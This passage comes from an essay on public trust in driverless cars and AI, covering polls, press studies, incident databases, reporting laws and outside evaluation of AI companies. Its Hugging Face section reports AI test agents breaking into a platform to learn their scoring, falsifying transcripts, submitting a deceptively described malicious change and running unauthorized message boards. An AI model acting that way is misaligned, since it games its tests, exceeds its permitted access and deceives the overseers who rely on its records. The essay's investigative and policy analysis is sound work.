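| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018, after the Uber crash | 73% |
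| March 2019 | About 75% |
| January 2023 | 68% |
| Early 2025 | 61% |

Fear rose by ten points after the crash and was still high a year later. By 2025 it had fallen to slightly below its level before the crash. Attitudes to flying recovered much faster after the Washington collision of 2025, perhaps because people could weigh one disaster against decades of safe flights.

The table also shows that fear fell by 15 points during 2017, and no single event explains the fall. That change was larger than the ten-point rise after Herzberg's death, so the rise alone is not clear proof that the crash affected opinion. The evidence is stronger because Morning Consult found a change in the same direction at the same time.

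Even if the crashes changed opinion, the polls can't show how much of the change came from the way journalists covered them. Two fatal crashes happened within a week, Uber stopped its tests, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to resume them. A reader who saw only a dry summary of these facts might also have become more worried. Forty percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the Uber crash. If the whole 14-point rise came from the other 60%, their opinion shifted by about 23 points, but they may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

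Some of the worry was also reasonable. Suppose test cars had driven a total of 20 million miles by then. If they were as safe as human drivers, they had about a 20% chance of causing at least one death over that distance. If they were ten times as dangerous, the chance was 89%. Herzberg's death was therefore evidence that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers, though far from conclusive, and it was stronger evidence about Uber's cars than about other companies' cars.

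Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same people before and after a crash. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) combined national surveys on vehicle automation from 2019 to 2025. Some households took part more than once, but the analysis kept only one response from each, so it cannot show how their answers changed.

Other studies follow the reaction more closely but for less time. *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology* analyses 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the 2018 crashes, a period too short to show whether a change lasted. YouGov's *Tesla's Autopilot woes cause bad buzz* covers about a week around the news of a later Tesla crash. The share of people who had heard anything about Tesla rose from 20% to 29.4%, and a score for whether they had heard good or bad things fell from 9.8 to −2.6. These figures measure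 what people had heard, which may differ from what they believed.

An experiment can isolate the effect of coverage by giving people different versions of the same news. In a 2018 study close to this design, Anania and colleagues found that people who saw positive headlines about driverless vehicles were more willing to ride in one than people who saw negative headlines. But such experiments measure answers given straight after reading, while the effect on the public depends on what people remember months later.

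### Optimistic articles and alarming headlines

News coverage of autonomous cars includes their potential benefits as well as crashes. In *Undifferentiated optimism and scandalized accidents*, Jelinski, Etzrodt and Engesser analysed 359 articles about autonomous driving, published between May 2017 and October 2018 by five leading German newspapers and news sites. Most had a neutral tone, but 59% mentioned at least one opportunity offered by the technology, while only 35% mentioned a risk.

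The articles were also vague. In 42% of them, the writer never indicated how much of the driving the car did, and 71% had no explanation of how the technology worked. The researchers counted 350 different terms for the vehicles, including "robot" and "self-steering car". Long articles were no more informative about the technology than short ones.

In the two weeks after an accident, the tone of the coverage became more negative, especially in headlines. The arguments in the articles did not become more pessimistic, and there was slightly more technical detail than usual. The change was moderate, so "scandalized" is a strong word for it. People who read only the headlines would have had a noticeably worse impression than people who read the articles. An earlier study of 540 German articles, by Taddicken and colleagues, also found that coverage was mostly positive but became less so after an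 accident.

These studies describe what newspapers printed, but neither measured what readers believed as a result. *From Incidents to Insights (2025)*, a paper on who takes responsibility after AI causes harm, argues that press reports are worth studying as a record of attitudes even where they record events poorly. It also describes the 2016 Tesla crash as the first recorded death involving a self-driving car, although Autopilot is a driver-assistance system. This shows that even specialists can blur the distinction that the German journalists left out.

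Confusing driver assistance with self-driving can lead people to trust driverless cars too little and driver assistance too much. When a Tesla on Autopilot crashes and a news story calls it self-driving, readers may trust Waymo's driverless cars less. When an optimistic article promises that autonomous cars will prevent most accidents, readers whose cars have only driver assistance may trust that system more.

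### How good publicity produces overtrust

Companies publicize their successes selectively, much as newspapers report crashes selectively. If a car completes a difficult route without help only one time in ten, and its maker films 20 attempts, there is an 88% chance that at least one will succeed. The maker can publish that video without faking anything, and a viewer who sees only that drive will probably think the car nearly always succeeds. The viewer would need to know how many attempts there were to correct that impression.

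News reports about new products often repeat evidence from demonstrations, because there may be no other evidence at launch. A demonstration shows what a system can do in conditions its maker chose, but safety depends on how often the system fails in the conditions users meet.

There is less direct evidence about the effect of positive publicity than about the effect of accident news. The experiment with headlines suggests that good news makes people more willing to use a system, and Super Cruise's adverts may have contributed to its owners' overtrust. But none of the studies above tracked whether readers of promotional stories later paid less attention to the road. Positive publicity is a plausible cause of overtrust, but the size of its effect is unknown.

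### American attitudes to AI in late 2026

AI in general now gets far more attention than driverless cars. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. The size of the gap depends on the wording, mainly because many people choose a middle answer if there is one. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% were equally concerned and excited.

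Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether people are more concerned than excited about AI. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and AI became a daily news subject. It has stayed within two points of 52% since then, through three more years of good and bad news.

Quinnipiac University asked a different question and found a different trend. In its March 2026 survey of 1,397 adults, 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44% a year earlier, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. Both trends could be accurate, because someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2025 could have become much more worried by 2026 without changing their answer to Pew.

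By the autumn, many people wanted AI development to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% said AI was developing too fast, including about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans. Another 27% said the pace was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which few wanted to stop AI development altogether. Most respondents thought the United States needed AI to compete, and many hoped for medical discoveries.

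### Worries that a safety record would not answer

Some people doubt that AI gives correct answers, and a good record could show that they are wrong. Others worry about what will happen if AI works, so their concern should not be read as undertrust.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, 76% of people were sceptical of AI's accuracy, the same as a year before. Over the same year, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points to 70%, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*. Doubts about accuracy are common, but they probably don't explain why more people now expect AI to do harm.

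Better performance would increase the worry about jobs, as it would for the taxi drivers who oppose Waymo. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told reporters covering the AP-NORC poll that he imagines a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate around the clock. UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes a national survey in which about 85% of respondents expected the spread of driverless cars to lead to job losses in ride-hailing and delivery, and 46% thought it would widen the income gap.

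Concern about AI's power is also partly separate from concern about its reliability. The CBS survey found that most Americans worry about AI models harming people on their own, and that even more worry about people using the models to harm others. A model that answers everyone accurately is also more useful to a fraudster. About eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which concerns who makes decisions rather than how often the system errs.

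Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned in September about future AI threatening human survival. The safety record of today's systems is weak evidence about that risk, because the concern is about more powerful systems. Relying on that record would repeat the mistake of trusting the 737 MAX because older 737s were safe. Researchers also can't estimate the rate of such disasters by waiting for several to occur. In the same poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, which could at least require evidence about each new system before its release.

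HotHardware reports that in Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of respondents said they would still want a human doctor involved in their care even if an AI system had proved more reliable. Some may doubt that the AI would be more reliable, or think that a doctor and an AI together would make fewer mistakes than either alone, and evidence could change their minds. Others may want a person who can explain the decision, take responsibility for it and listen to them, however rarely the machine was wrong.

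## Reporting and investigating AI incidents

The news is a poor guide to how often AI systems fail, so several organizations have tried to keep a fuller record. But the two best-known public collections take most of their entries from the news and share many of its gaps. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require companies to report some failures to the authorities. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also began giving outside researchers much more access to their records and staff.

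### Two collections built from the news

Anyone can report an event to the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project that opened to the public in 2020. The site encourages people to submit even if they aren't sure the event qualifies, and editors then decide whether it does. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes the database as a collection of harms and near harms. A weakness that hasn't yet hurt anybody counts as an "issue". Further failures of the same kind by the same system are "variants" of an existing incident, so one entry can cover a single wrongful arrest or thousands of false answers. By 2024 the editors had catalogued over 750 incidents from more than 3,000 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024).

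The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, uses software to find AI incidents. A news-tracking service groups articles about the same event, and an AI system picks out the events that involve AI and sorts them by country, severity and type of harm. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* puts the service's intake at over 150,000 articles a day, while another OECD page puts it at more than a million. A larger intake would find more incidents even if AI systems failed no more often. The choice of method also affects how many incidents are found. When researchers looked for incidents involving workers, they found 600 in the OECD's monitor and 57 in the AI Incident Database.

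Neither method can find a failure that nobody has made public. In 2009, Computer Weekly published subpostmasters' accounts of false shortfalls in Horizon, which Post Office branches had been using for about ten years. Until then, a collection built from the news would probably not have included Horizon's failures.

As with the news stories about driverless cars, the number of reported failures can rise even as each use of AI becomes safer. If people use AI three times as much, the failure rate halves, and journalists report twice the share of failures, the count triples (3 × ½ × 2 = 3).

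A falling count is just as hard to interpret. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts incidents into 14 themes and finds that some take up a growing share of coverage, some come and go, and some are declining. A theme may decline because the problem has eased or because editors have lost interest in it. The AI Incident Database notes on its website that air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Neither collection of AI incidents records how often people use the systems, so nobody can calculate a comparable rate from them.

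### What companies must report

Companies know about many failures that never reach the news. The three laws below require them to report the most serious ones to a public authority.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Developers of the largest models |
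| To whom | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law | Death or injury from tampering with a model or losing control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Much the same as in California |
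| Deadline | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for infrastructure | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident happened |
| Start | December 2027 for most high-risk uses, August 2028 for AI built into regulated products | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| What the public sees | No routine publication | An anonymized yearly summary, from 2027 | A yearly report |

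Article 73 was due to take effect in August 2026, but that May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk systems, and without them the article has little to apply to. Under a separate duty, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" since August 2025.

In December 2026, California's is the only one of the three duties in full operation, and its first public summary has not appeared yet. The state laws may not last. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi criticizes Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal bill that would override significant parts of state AI law.

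### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to learn how their test was scored. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but it invited them back twice, and they spent six in total.

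METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, about six weeks after the break-in. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They also obtained about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

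The investigators got much better evidence by going back to OpenAI for more data. At first they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out that the data was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search. The investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to trace each one to a transcript. From this they estimated that they had a little over 90% of the relevant activity. If they had been unable to ask for more, they would have had to trust the company's selection.

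OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. It let METR publish only thirty word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report to the company had over a hundred. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR was free to describe the terms of the investigation, and said that OpenAI had removed nothing else important except where the report noted it.

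The agreed scope limited the investigation more than the redactions did. METR and OpenAI settled on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or what the company planned to fix. An air-crash inquiry with the same limits could reconstruct the last flight but not examine maintenance or the airline's earlier flights. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved and search the training data for similar incidents. METR could not run the main model in this case because OpenAI had shut it down.

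The records were also less trustworthy than a flight recorder's. Some agents had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and METR found false entries in about 7% of them, all small and easy to spot. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Its summaries could be too charitable. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis but could not rule it out.

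METR also disclosed that its staff knew their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. The staff stand by their conclusions, but any investigator who needs an invitation will face the same pressure.

### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and much the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessors have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be accountable to the public, but some of its safety information is commercially sensitive or would be useful to malicious actors. It therefore lets outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions, instead of publishing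 everything itself. This is trust by proxy, in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, and it depends on what the proxy is allowed to examine and report.

UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of assessor at Anthropic. At the lowest level, groups such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval. METR is the only assessor at the highest level. Anthropic can't block METR's reports but can remove certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers what kind of information was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified.

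OpenAI has also promised to introduce a similar approach, UA.News reports. Outsiders had already found problems the companies had missed. METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises in 2026, one at each company, in which researchers attacked the systems that monitor AI agents inside the company. Both uncovered new vulnerabilities.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, but METR works under an agreement and lacks those inspectors' legal powers. The companies have pledged to the White House to work with independent evaluators, which makes ending such an agreement more awkward but does not give METR a right to stay.

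### Low risk, inadequate evidence

METR's October review shows what an outside assessor can add. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend.

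*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) also rated the risk as probably low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or training. The reviewers called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had read a fuller internal version, and examples missing from the public one led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

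Reviewers can accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it without contradiction. If Anthropic would have reached the same risk rating even if the risk had been higher, then trust based on that rating is unwarranted, even if the rating is correct. The reviewers' own reason for reassurance will also stop applying, because it depends on the limits of current models and the next models will be more capable.

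This review came before METR's staff moved in, and Anthropic had the right to veto it. The company removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. This counts in Anthropic's favour, because the review was unflattering. But a company's right to veto reviews makes the published ones weaker evidence, even if it never uses that right, because readers can't know whether it has blocked others.

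Anthropic redacted far more of METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that publishing it could show other developers how to go faster, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check (quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That assessment was also separate from the new arrangement, which allows fewer kinds of redaction. It will be clearer how independent the resident assessors are when one of them wants to publish something the company would much rather keep private.

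METR published a companion review the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold, a caveat that readers would have missed if they saw only the word "low".

### How this compares with aviation

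Pilots who report an honest mistake to NASA can usually avoid a penalty. California's law protects employees who work on safety from retaliation if they report serious dangers, and it requires the largest developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. But the law doesn't offer leniency to a company or an engineer who admits a mistake, so they have less incentive to report one than a pilot does.

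Aviation's investigators are also more independent than AI's. The NTSB doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash or publish its findings. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It therefore has little financial reason to please them, but it still needs their consent to get access.

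The laws are weakest on near misses. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. In California it would probably have been reportable only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute whether they had. Article 73 likewise depends on harm that has already happened. The AI Incident Database accepts near harms, but they have to become known first. Under rules like these, the United crew that narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles would not have had to report it.

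None of the three laws requires companies to state how many people used a system or how often, so the authorities will receive incident counts without knowing how much the systems were used, as NHTSA does for driverless cars. The public will see little of what the authorities receive, and an engineer can't learn how to prevent a failure from a yearly total. NASA, by contrast, publishes individual reports with the names removed, so a pilot can read how another crew misread a chart.

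### Whether aviation is a fair model

Aviation has one main product and a clear idea of what an accident is, whereas AI systems write essays, screen job applicants and drive cars, and specialists still disagree about what counts as AI. The AI Incident Database acknowledges this contrast and revises its entry rules as new cases arrive. An accident rate for one task, such as wrongly refused benefits per thousand decisions, would be meaningful, although an overall rate for AI would mean very little. Finding hazards doesn't require a rate. Reports to ASRS lead to corrected charts even though ASRS can't measure the rate of near misses.

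Investigating an AI incident can be useful even though AI changes fast. An AI company may replace a model within months, whereas airliners fly for decades, and OpenAI had switched off the main model in the Hugging Face attack before METR's report appeared. But much of what METR learned applies to other models. The test's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way, and it was usually agents that had unknowingly received impossible tasks that looked for ways to cheat. Any company can check its own tests for such tasks. Several researchers also told METR that the models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May, and similar boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. An early report might have prompted OpenAI and others to look for these boards before July.

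Secrecy is a harder problem. An airline reveals little of value when it describes a confusing taxiway, but a full account of an AI incident may help hackers or reveal how a company trains its models. A regulator could receive the full account and publish only what others need to prevent a repeat, much as NASA removes names from reports. This should work for an incident such as an impossible test. It would work less well for METR's study of research speed, where even describing some of the redactions risked revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

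### Whether publishing incidents raises trust

No experiments seem to test how people respond to a company's published record of AI incidents. The nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Petersen et al., 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Danes and Americans. People who read clear information about a vaccine's drawbacks were less willing to take it than people who read vague reassurance, but they trusted the health authorities more.

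In *Health plan members' views about disclosure of medical errors*, Mazor and colleagues (2004) asked 958 members of an American health plan to imagine that a doctor had made a mistake in their care. Those whose doctor fully admitted the mistake reported more trust and were less likely to say they would change doctors. But participants knew about the mistake whether or not the doctor fully admitted it, whereas the public may never learn of a failure that a company keeps quiet about.

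If AI is similar, publishing incidents will lower trust in the system and raise trust in whoever published them. The forecasting experiments give some reason to expect the first effect, since people avoided a model after seeing its errors even when it was still the better forecaster. Cruise shows the reverse of the second effect, since it lost the regulator's confidence by leaving the dragging out of its account.

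If incident reports lower trust in a system that people had trusted too much, that is an improvement. The greater danger is that trust will fall most in the more careful developer. A developer that looks hard for failures and publishes them may seem worse than a careless one, just as an airline may seem less safe because its crews report more near misses. If customers then switch to the careless developer, both companies will have a reason to publish less. Requiring every developer to report would reduce this disadvantage but not remove it, because a company that doesn't look for failures has few to report.
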